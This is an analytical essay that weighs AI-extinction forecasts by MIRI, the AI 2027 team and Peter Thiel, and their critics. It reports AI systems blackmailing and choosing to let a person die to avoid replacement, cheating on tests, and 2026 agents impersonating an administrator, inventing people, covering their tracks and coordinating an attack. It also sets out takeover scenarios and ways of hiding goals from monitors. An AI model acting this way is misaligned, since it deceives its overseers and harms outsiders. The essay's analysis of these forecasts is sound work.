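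MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 essay that both men reviewed, explains why a wrong goal would matter. Companies want AI that can finish long and difficult projects, which requires a system that keeps finding ways around obstacles. The chess program Stockfish already does this on a small scale, changing its plans whenever an opponent interferes while still trying to win. A more general system with an unintended goal would treat an attempt to retrain it or switch it off as one more obstacle. Money, computers and energy would help it pursue almost any goal, as in Carlsmith's argument.

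A superintelligence of this kind would then displace humanity. People could threaten it by building a rival, and they depend on land, sunlight and air that it could put to other uses. Even if it ignored them, the waste heat from its factories might make the Earth uninhabitable. MIRI compares humanity to crabgrass on a construction site. As a minimum estimate of the system's abilities, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, completing almost 200 years of thought a week. MIRI concedes that the scientists' experiments would not speed up by nearly as much.

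Finally, engineers get only one try. They can correct a system's faults while it is too weak to defeat humanity, but the corrections must already have worked by the time it is strong enough. Testing it beforehand might not help, because a system that would seize power if it could has a reason to behave well until it can. MIRI compares such tests to predicting how someone would use power in office by watching how they use it in a board game, when they know they are being watched.

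The forecast is conditional, like the one in *The Limits to Growth*. It applies to superintelligence built with anything like today's methods, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a worldwide ban would prevent the disaster. It is still extremely confident. Even if someone will certainly build a superintelligence, the forecast comes true only if the system has the wrong goals, a reason to remove people and the ability to do it. For the probabilities of those three conditions to multiply to 90%, they must average about 97%.

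### Predicting the end without the path

One of the three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that destroys humanity. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the story "isn't a prediction", because it takes only a few plausible choices to make any single path very unlikely. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the path because many paths lead to it. An outcome can be likely even if each path to it is unlikely, so nobody can refute the book by multiplying together the probabilities of the steps in Sable's story.

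Chess is a good example of a predictable outcome with an unpredictable path. An amateur who plays Stockfish has no idea what its moves will be but can be sure of losing. Chess federations even have a formula for this. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%, whatever openings the players choose.

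The formula works because players have recorded millions of games, everybody knows each side's goal, and the two sides start with equal armies under rules that neither can change. Skill counts for much less when the armies are unequal. If Stockfish has only a king against a king and a queen, any beginner who has learned the standard checkmate will beat it.

The war in Afghanistan shows how such a prediction can fail. Anyone comparing the two sides in 2001 could have predicted that the United States would defeat the Taliban, and American forces did drive them from power in about two months. But in 2021 the Taliban retook Kabul. American goals had changed several times, the Taliban could retreat and wait, and the outcome depended on what Afghans and American voters would put up with. Someone predicting that outcome would have needed to know a good deal about the path the war would take.

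MIRI could answer that the gap in that war was too small, since its own comparison is between a modern army and one from the eleventh century. The physicist and science fiction writer Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, objects to the chess comparison. He argues that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, however clever the planner, and that nobody could prepare a worldwide attack without being noticed. MIRI draws the opposite lesson from the difference between chess and life, arguing that real life offers far more possible moves, so the weaker side can't guard against them all.

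Extra options do favour whoever is better at finding them, but each one still takes time and materials. Much depends on what the superintelligence starts with. A system that already runs factories, laboratories and power stations is in a much better position than one confined to a data centre, and how much control people will have handed over by then depends on the path events take. The chess comparison is good evidence that a superintelligence could beat us in ways we can't foresee, but it doesn't justify 97%.

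MIRI also argues that not knowing the system's goal is no comfort, because most possible goals would be bad for humanity. Similarly, a lottery player doesn't have a 50% chance of winning just because the only outcomes are winning and losing. But a lottery draws tickets at random, whereas developers train systems to behave well and discard many that don't. We can't infer much from the proportion of bad goals among all possible goals until we know how strongly training favours the good ones.

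### "More theology than science"

Barnett and colleagues have a commercial interest in the dispute. The three founded Mechanize, which builds environments for training AI agents and hopes to eventually automate all work. The ban that MIRI wants would probably put them out of business. This is a reason to check their arguments carefully, though Yudkowsky and Soares have also staked their careers on one side.

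Their most serious complaint is that the theory makes no testable predictions about earlier, weaker systems. They say it would be unreasonable to ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof. But in the chapter on why training goes wrong, they counted about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and found almost no experiments.

The book's online supplement lists six kinds of evidence. In tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, and several models chose to let a person die to avoid being replaced. An earlier Claude model regularly cheated on coding tasks. xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update, and chatbots drove some users to delusion and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares write that this is just what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues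 reply that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and that Hitler was a person, so all of this behaviour is human.

One commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues called the alien drives a red herring, because a human who became superintelligent might be just as dangerous. That seems right, since the argument requires only that a system's goals conflict with ours, whether or not those goals are strange.

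The critics have a stronger argument about good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of anybody. A co-worker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

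If misbehaviour supports the theory, its absence must count against the theory, as with the warning shots that Carlsmith expected. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably say that both are weak evidence, but they can't count only the misbehaviour.

Barnett and colleagues also object to theories about idealised, extremely powerful beings and to long chains of abstract reasoning, but these objections are weaker. Physicists wrote careful papers about strangelets, which nobody had seen, and one of their safety arguments took about 30 steps. Their reasoning was scientific because they listed the conditions for a disaster and looked for evidence about each. Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast requires that training produce the wrong goals, and they support this condition mainly by comparing training with evolution.

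One weakness of that comparison is that natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which hold very little of what its brain will learn, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in an artificial network. Barnett and colleagues think upbringing is a better comparison. A child raised where everybody considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to agree. MIRI accepts that training is less random than evolution but thinks both find simple solutions first and then build on them. Both comparisons are only suggestive, and experiments on AI systems are a better way to find out what training does.

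The book's parables make it harder to find the premises. Clara Collier, who has no stake in Mechanize, made a similar criticism in *More Was Possible*, calling the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing and finding that some premises "aren't fully explained". A parable does no harm if the author also states the argument without it, as MIRI's essay mostly does. The dragon parable is worse because it assumes the point in dispute. To those who say that AI may improve slowly, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that enslaved dragons would roast their masters once fully grown, however long that took. This takes for granted that people couldn't make the dragons safe while they were growing.

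The last feature on the list is the choice between perfect success and extinction. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between AI too weak to resist control and AI that can kill everyone. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage, in which engineers can watch them fail and fix them. OpenAI's models became much more obedient this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without anyone solving alignment in general.

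This is the best answer to "one try", but it also contains an untested link. Repairs that work on AI systems too weak to overpower us might not work on systems that could. The history of cars and aircraft favours the optimists, but an AI, unlike a car, might have a reason to hide its faults from engineers. Neither side can safely run the experiment that would settle the question. If that alone made a forecast theological, the confident forecast that step-by-step repairs will keep us safe would be theological too.

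Defenders of the book sometimes go further and say that its argument is logical, so a demand for experiments misses the point. Another commenter on the forum made this reply and added that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. A claim can be untestable in practice without being false, but a valid argument is only as certain as its premises, and a premise about what training does to a neural network is an empirical claim. If evidence for it is unavailable until late, it makes sense to be less sure, whether one's estimate is 90% or zero.

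### Why a simple model may leave out the danger

Scientists who can't run an experiment often study a mathematical model instead. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked what such a model would need to test arguments like MIRI's. They considered the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction, but took no side on whether the risk is real.

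They explain their method with a rocket analogy. Alice has pointed her rocket at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test Bob's argument, however precise it is in other ways, but a cruder model with a moving Moon might.

For the argument about AI, they found that a model would need at least these features:

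- The things people care about must be made of smaller parts. A model in which the system chooses between two buttons marked "help" and "harm" leaves out the difficulty of defining harm.
- The system must be able to change or dismantle almost anything around it.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The system must have some way around its restrictions, such as acting through others, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions, or using something its designers did not know about.

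To prove anything with the model, experts must also find a nearly ideal strategy for each goal and show that it is nearly ideal. They can do this for some versions of poker but not for the real world. Each feature on the list makes the model more complicated and the proof harder, so any model that researchers can solve will probably lack something the argument depends on. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger, if there is one.

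Chess fails this test as a model of AI takeover because its pieces can't be taken apart for other uses and a player can't tamper with the rules. Kovarik and colleagues remark that chess accurately models the game people play, but not a war between two medieval kingdoms.

Kovarik and colleagues' result is a fair defence against the complaint that nobody has proved the book's thesis in a simplified setting, but it does not support a figure above 90%. The hypothesis concerns goals pursued without limit and leaves open how far a goal can be pursued before it becomes dangerous, so even a proof would not show whether any system people actually build would be dangerous. They also note that an environment too complicated for proofs can still be useful for experiments. The internet, where AI agents got loose in 2026, is one such environment.

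### The incidents of 2026

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), written for the book's first anniversary, lists the year's new AI abilities and a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their restrictions. Each item is evidence for the book's forecast only if the rival view predicted it less well.

AI's new abilities can't help us choose between MIRI and the founders of a company that wants to automate all work, because both expect AI to become very capable. Agents learned to complete software tasks that take people hours, and Anthropic found that its model Mythos could hack as well as a national government.

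In May and June, agents at OpenAI took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving their tasks together. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes how they made an account whose name matched an administrator's except for one Cyrillic letter. This counts against the view that it is easy to make AI behave. But Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted, as one of the most plausible future risks, so they could have expected something like the wiki, though perhaps not the impersonation.

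During a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability, another agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade a real maintainer to approve it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Some aggression was to be expected in such a test, but the agent had no permission to target outsiders. MIRI had written in 2025 that systems would act more goal-oriented as they got better at long tasks and would treat people in their way as obstacles. The incident fits that prediction better than it fits Barnett and colleagues' picture of models that keep getting easier to control. The agent also acted through other people, which is one of the ways around restrictions that Kovarik and colleagues list.

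The attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, is the most informative case. In July, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether they can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to METR's investigation, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and 700 of the agents worked together to attack the site. They had found a general method for recovering the answer to any task in the test. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something, often after the group pressured them.

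Those sacrifices would be hard to explain if each agent had only been chasing its own score. They suggest that training had produced something other than what the developers rewarded, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But teamwork and peer pressure are also common in the human writing that models learn from, so Barnett and colleagues can cite the same behaviour as evidence for their theory of human drives. The scale of the attack surprised Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, although she had worried about AI takeover for years. Neither side seems to have forecast anything so large for 2026.

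Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares's account of training implied a 50% chance of incidents this serious within a year of the book's publication, and their critics' account implied 20%. A reader who had put 10% on the first account should now put about 22% on it. That is a substantial increase, but it leaves the reader far from certain and applies only to the claim about training. The agents were cheating on tests, which is little evidence about whether a superintelligence would have a reason to remove humanity, or would succeed if it tried.

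Yudkowsky and colleagues also chose which events to list, and a full account would include the millions of people who use AI every day without such trouble. The incidents don't settle the argument about having only one try, either. They happened in the middle stage that Barnett and colleagues described, when systems could evade control in some circumstances but not others, and people discovered and investigated them. But repairs depend on companies noticing failures and admitting them. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only at the end of July, and METR's August report showed that it was worse than the company's first account implied. Moody adds that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for months before telling anyone.

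### Forecasts with deadlines

Internet of Bugs' *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* repeats the charge that no evidence could ever change these predictions. But Yudkowsky has made predictions that time could refute. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". As Shariatmadari notes, a serial doom-monger can still be right, but the failed prediction is a reason to give less weight to Yudkowsky's confidence, especially where the argument depends on his judgment.

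Soares has now set a deadline too. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. If people are still here in October 2036, a sceptic who had put the risk at 1% will have given that outcome a probability of 99%, and Soares less than 50%. The result would favour the sceptic by about two to one or more.

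Cotra has made a forecast that people can check much sooner, in early 2027. In her account of the Hugging Face attack, she wrote that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation of their own inside an AI company.

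## AI 2027: a dated story and its grades so far

Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome is easier to predict than the path to it. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a team of forecasters (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), describes one possible path almost month by month over the next few years, with figures for computing power, revenue and public opinion, so that people could later see who had been right. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had worked at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material as a story.

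OpenBrain, the leading company in the story, is invented, and so is its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The version that ends badly has six links:

1. AI takes over programming (technical). By March 2027 OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply.
2. AI speeds up AI research (technical). OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster in early 2026 than they would without AI's help, three times as fast in January 2027, and about fifty times as fast by that September.
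3. China steals a model called Agent-2 in February 2027, and the two countries race (political). DeepCent stays about two months behind.
4. Training gives a later model, Agent-4, goals that nobody intended (technical). In September 2027 researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their work on alignment.
5. Somebody leaks the researchers' memo, and in October a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 (political).
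6. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and AI takes over (technical and political). The successor wins the trust of politicians and generals and strikes a secret bargain with China's AI. In mid-2030 the system that they build together kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In a second ending, OpenBrain slows down after the leak and people stay in control.

### The most likely year

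Kokotajlo and colleagues called the story their best guess and wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy", so it was a forecast as well as a scenario. 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were later. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 and that the others' were in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five of the futures they imagined were slower.

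Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and less in each later year. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, and she sees an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027. A reader who sees only one story, with 2027 in its title, will easily miss this.

The way the team wrote the story also sped up its timeline. They wrote one period, then repeatedly asked what would most plausibly come next. Max Harms, who agrees with them that AI will probably kill everyone, pointed out in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that people who plan building projects this way usually finish late. He called the result "unrealistically smooth". Suppose twenty different shocks, such as a war over Taiwan or a tariff on chips, could each slow AI down, and each has an independent 5% chance of happening before 2028. A story made of likely events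 would leave out all of them, yet there is a 64% chance that at least one will happen. Harms predicted that the story would therefore seem too fast in hindsight, and wished the team had warned readers of this more prominently.

### Marcus's lottery tickets

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the scenario substitutes storytelling for forecasting. For instance, readers learn that the president has seen Agent-3 in a briefing, but not how anyone built it. Marcus also suspects that the vivid detail makes the story feel more likely, as it did for the analysts Tversky and Kahneman studied.

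His complaint about missing mechanisms is only partly fair. He compares one of the breakthroughs, "neuralese", to the jargon in *Star Trek*, but a box beside the story explains it. AI systems reason by writing words to themselves, and each word or part of a word carries about 17 bits of information. With neuralese, a system would instead pass itself thousands of numbers that people could not read. Researchers at Meta published a version in 2024, which shows that neuralese is possible but is little evidence that a leading company will adopt it by the spring of 2027.

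Marcus then supposed that the story needed eight events to happen, gave each a 5% chance, treated them as independent, and got a combined probability of about 4 in 100 billion. He called the 5% generous. But a company that has automated its coding is much more likely to speed up its research, so the later figures should be higher. Eight events at 50% each give 0.4%, and eight at 80% give 17%, so his tiny result comes almost entirely from choosing 5%. He was also multiplying the chances of each event happening on schedule, though a late event could make the story's dates wrong without preventing the disaster.

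Marcus doubted that reliable agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025, and thought it far more likely that they would remain at the demonstration stage for years. He was roughly right about 2025 but wrong that the demonstration stage would last for years. By the second quarter of 2026, according to figures that Kwa (2026) analysed, Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

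### A curve that reaches infinity

The mathematical model that came with the date for the superhuman coder had a more serious fault than the story did. METR measures an AI system by its "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. The model started with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success in 2025 and calculated when the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland put the necessary horizon at ten years of human working time.

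The forecasters gave about 40% of the weight to a curve on which the horizon doubles at a steady rate and about 40% to one on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then n doublings on the second curve take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + ... + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

The answer never exceeds 45 months, however large n is. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years, whatever AI can do today and however long a task a superhuman coder must manage. Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years (20,000 hours) takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months. A system that started with a horizon of 15 billionths of a second would need about 52 doublings but would get there only eight months later. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, the lower starting point would add more than 13 years.

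A computational physicist who worked through the code in 2025 pointed out this property. A curve that later becomes absurd can still be useful over a short stretch, but the forecaster needs evidence for its shape. The team had little evidence and treated the 10% as exact. The physicist fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, and both fit about equally well. By 2030, one curve had reached infinity and the other had reached a task length of a few months.

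The team preferred a second model, which they said depended less on the curve. But it used the same curve for part of the forecast, and the team had chosen its starting date by judgment instead of calculating it from the test scores they described. The physicist also found that neither model had produced the graph printed with the story.

Lifland checked the critique for errors before it appeared, accepted some of its points and rejected others, and revised the model. In July 2025 the team announced that their changes had pushed the median back by a year and a half, and in December they replaced the graph. In the original model, a set of guesses had looked like a calculation, and an outsider could discover this because the team had published the code.

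### How the team graded itself

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace. A pace of 1 means reality moved as fast as the story, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the story came out. In the story, a company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI took about six months to reach that value, so its pace was roughly a third.

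| Measure | *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Time horizon on coding tasks | Central path of the team's model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results by category and concluded in February 2026 that events were moving at about 65% of the story's pace. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule. In July, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%.

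Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, and the grades vary considerably with the method. The time horizon scores 1.04 against the model but 0.66 against the mistaken graph that readers saw in 2025. Averaging over single predictions instead of categories would have raised the February grade to 75%. But they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, and they used the lower average for their headline.

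At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become 32, so the events it places in early 2027 would begin around December of that year. This grade is good evidence about how fast the early steps are happening, but it can't show whether a later step will fail to happen.

### Dates that moved out and came back

Lifland and Kokotajlo have changed their dates several times, and the changes are easy to misread because the dates refer to different milestones. At publication, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, three years later than in the story. The team later switched to the Automated Coder, a milestone they count as reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work.

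| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April change partly to new data showing that time horizons were doubling faster. Kokotajlo also disclosed that he had cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which is a much more subjective reason.

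All of these changes came before any deadline had passed, so none of them rescued a failed prophecy. The August forecasts are precise enough to score. Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, while Lifland gave it about 50%. If it hasn't arrived by then, that will favour Lifland's forecast over Kokotajlo's by about five to one. The forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, so a government-imposed pause would excuse a miss, but ordinary delays should not.

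The biggest change came in November, in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) reports that the investigators spent 11 weeks on the study. They examined internal performance data, interviewed about 15 employees and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. They tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, that is a speed-up of about 1.7 times (2^0.8).

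Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also put the speed-up at 1.7, which they thought meant reality was five months ahead of the story. In August, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. They also forecast another milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

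That is a large revision to base mainly on one report. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. By the same arithmetic, 1.4 would mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues also ran simpler extrapolations, which mostly put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But several of these used Anthropic's figures or employees' estimates of how much AI helps them, so those could all be wrong for the same reason.

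### Which links anyone has tested

| Link | Evidence by December 2026 | Not yet observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coding | Eightfold increase in code merged at Anthropic | A company that could do without human engineers |
| 2. Faster research | METR's estimate of doubled progress | The tenfold and fiftyfold speed-ups |
| 3. Theft and race | Competition between American and Chinese developers | Theft of a leading model |
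| 4. Misaligned systems | Agents that cheated and attacked outside systems | A system that hides lasting goals of its own |
| 5. Decision to continue | Companies carrying on despite warnings | A vote to keep using a system that seems to be sabotaging its makers |
| 6. Takeover | None | All of it |

Even the first link is hard to measure. Kwa argues that if the code is as good and as concise as before, eight times as much of it implies that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output. Some colleagues at METR disagree. An earlier METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought the programmers AI helped most had been less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at about four times.

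METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) separates the early links in the chain from the late ones. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

The fourth link is going differently from the story. In the story, OpenBrain's systems cause no dramatic incidents before the memo leaks. Harms, however, expected agents to be trying to escape their data centres by August 2027, and the attack on Hugging Face came a year before that. Open misbehaviour like this might make the fifth link less likely, because officials who remember a real attack may be harder to reassure than the story's committee.

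### What early hits say about the ending

As with Carlsmith's premises, the whole chain becomes more likely when its early predictions come true, but the later predictions don't necessarily become more likely.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their forecast up to the end of 2026 was "substantially more grounded" than the rest, because they had mostly extended existing trends. The later links depend on what goals a system will acquire, how a committee will vote and what an AI cleverer than people will do. Someone who is good at extending trends could still be hopeless at predicting these things. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the authors have insight into the later links, and that their chance of doing this well on the early ones is 60% if they have that insight and 50% if they don't. Their early success then raises the 30% only to 34%.

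AI 2027 has two endings, one in which humanity goes extinct and one in which it survives. They share every event until OpenBrain decides what to do about Agent-4, so correct predictions about earlier events can't be evidence for one ending over the other. Similarly, data up to 2020 could hardly distinguish the World3 model's collapse from its gentler runs.

A better argument for letting the early links affect the late ones is that if AI makes research many times faster, people will have less time to notice a fault, and a rival two months behind will seem more threatening. Someone who thinks haste causes bad decisions should therefore raise the probability of the fifth link when the second comes true. But the claim that haste leads to a fatal decision is itself a political judgment, and the grades so far don't cover it.

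In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) gives a different reason to discount the correct predictions, calling such scenarios "design documents, not forecasts". In his view, the authors collected the plans of engineers and executives who had trillions of dollars to carry them out, so a correct prediction shows only that the companies did what they intended. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, likewise suggests that the scenario is partly fiction that grew out of the AI laboratories' way of thinking.

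This fits the first two links well, since AI companies openly want to automate coding and research. But plans often fail. Marcus mentions the driverless cars that companies had promised everyone by 2017. He expected the plans for AI agents to run years late as well, so their success counts against his view, whoever had the idea first. Kokotajlo also correctly predicted at least one event that no AI company planned. In 2021 he predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China, which it did in 2022, earlier than he expected. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda, which had not happened by the time *AI 2027* appeared.

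Recht's objection is strongest against anyone who uses AI 2027's early correct predictions as evidence for its ending. No company plans to let spies steal its best model or to let that model deceive it. Recht does say the companies want a machine god that will kill people or keep them as pets, but he cites no plan for either.

A dispute between Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker in the autumn of 2026 raised the question of how to argue about such an ending. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, with money staked on the audience's vote. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) and suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions. That is a good standard, but his next essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), didn't follow it. It opens with the biological weapons and the drones that hunt down survivors, the one part of the story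 on which nobody would be left to collect a bet. Pinker adds that Alexander has given no date for extinction but that the authors' most likely year was 2027. But 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, not extinction. In the story, people die in mid-2030, and Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

No bet could settle the part of the story set in 2028 and 2029. In those years the AI hides its aims so well that most people think alignment has been solved, and those who had predicted disaster are mocked. A world with safe AI would look much the same, so two calm years would not count against the story. The charge that nothing could count against it is fair for those years but wrong for 2027, when the story includes a stolen model, research running many times faster, and AI that no longer reasons in readable English. Kokotajlo and colleagues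 accept that the last of these may not happen. They write that if the systems that automate AI research still reason mostly in honest English, people will notice misaligned goals much more easily, and the story should be "importantly different and more optimistic".

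## Peter Thiel's Antichrist lectures: a similar chain argued from scripture

Peter Thiel says openly that his forecast is partly theology. Barnett and colleagues compared Yudkowsky and Soares's method to theology as a criticism, whereas Thiel takes some of his premises directly from the Bible. He co-founded PayPal and Palantir, which sells data-analysis and surveillance software to governments. In September and October 2025 he gave four lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the enemy of Christ who, in Christian teaching, will appear before the world ends. Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures* (2025) described the talks as off the record, but recordings soon reached journalists. He has since lectured on the subject in Paris, Rome and Nashville.

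### From the atomic bomb to the Antichrist

Thiel had explained the idea a year earlier in the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, an interview recorded in October 2024. He discussed two stories from the early 1900s, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, in which the Antichrist comes to rule the world. Thiel thinks both have a plot hole, because the Antichrist wins power with hypnotic speeches and neither author explains why people submit. His "speculative thesis" is that fear would make them submit. Since 1945 people have known that weapons could destroy civilisation, so a would-be ruler could talk constantly about Armageddon, the last battle in the Book of Revelation, and offer "peace and safety".

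Au-Yeung (2025), reporting on the lectures for the *Wall Street Journal*, gives the events in much the same order. The events form a chain of five links, and Thiel supports each one differently.

| Link | What Thiel offers in support |
|---|---|
| 1. Technology makes people fear a catastrophe | Observation: weapons that could cause one exist |
| 2. Frightened people demand global control | Political observation: what scientists, film-makers and politicians have said since 1945 |
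| 3. A world government takes power by promising peace and safety | Fiction, comparisons with conquerors such as Napoleon, and a verse by St Paul |
| 4. It becomes a tyranny | Political theory: nobody could check its power or move elsewhere |
| 5. It is the Antichrist, and its rule ends in Armageddon | Scripture |

In *Voyages to the End of the World*, a November 2025 essay in First Things, Thiel and Sam Wolfe collected examples of the second link. The 1946 film *One World or None?* presented worldwide control of atomic energy as a matter of life or death. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, thought lasting peace required a world government. In 1963 President Kennedy called for an international system that could settle disputes and allow countries to abolish their arms.

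Later events count against the third link. The Soviet Union opposed an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and the treaty that followed Kennedy's speech within two months only limited nuclear tests. Over eighty years of fear, countries have signed treaties and accepted inspectors but have not formed a world government.

Thiel may once have thought that link impossible. *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (Cesarale and Pasquinelli, 2026) quotes a 2004 essay in which he called a world state "a logical impossibility" unless aliens invaded. He was drawing on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist and Nazi supporter who thought politics always needs an enemy, so he may have been explaining Schmitt's view rather than his own. If the view was his own, he needs to say what has changed his mind since, and it can't be the atomic bomb, which had existed since 1945.

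*Peter Thiel in Rome* (Spadaro, 2026) reports the rough odds Thiel gave there in March 2026. He thought a world war unlikely, a just peace somewhat possible, and most likely of all, at better than even odds, an "unjust peace", meaning a settlement in which people give up freedom for security. Predicting an unjust peace is a much weaker claim than the third link, because several rival governments could impose one without uniting. The prediction is also hard to score, since people disagree about the justice of almost any peace.

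### Scripture as evidence

Unlike other readers, those who believe that God revealed the future to the biblical writers have a reason to accept the fifth link. But even they have to be sure that Thiel has understood the passages and that the passages refer to our time.

Several critics think Thiel has misunderstood the passages he cites. He calls "peace and safety" the Antichrist's slogan, citing Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Michaelson, in *Peter Thiel's Surprisingly Simple Antichrist*, replies that the passage describes complacent people, who say "Peace and safety" just before destruction surprises them. Paul praises the believers who expect it. On that reading, someone who warns of disaster resembles the believers more than the Antichrist.

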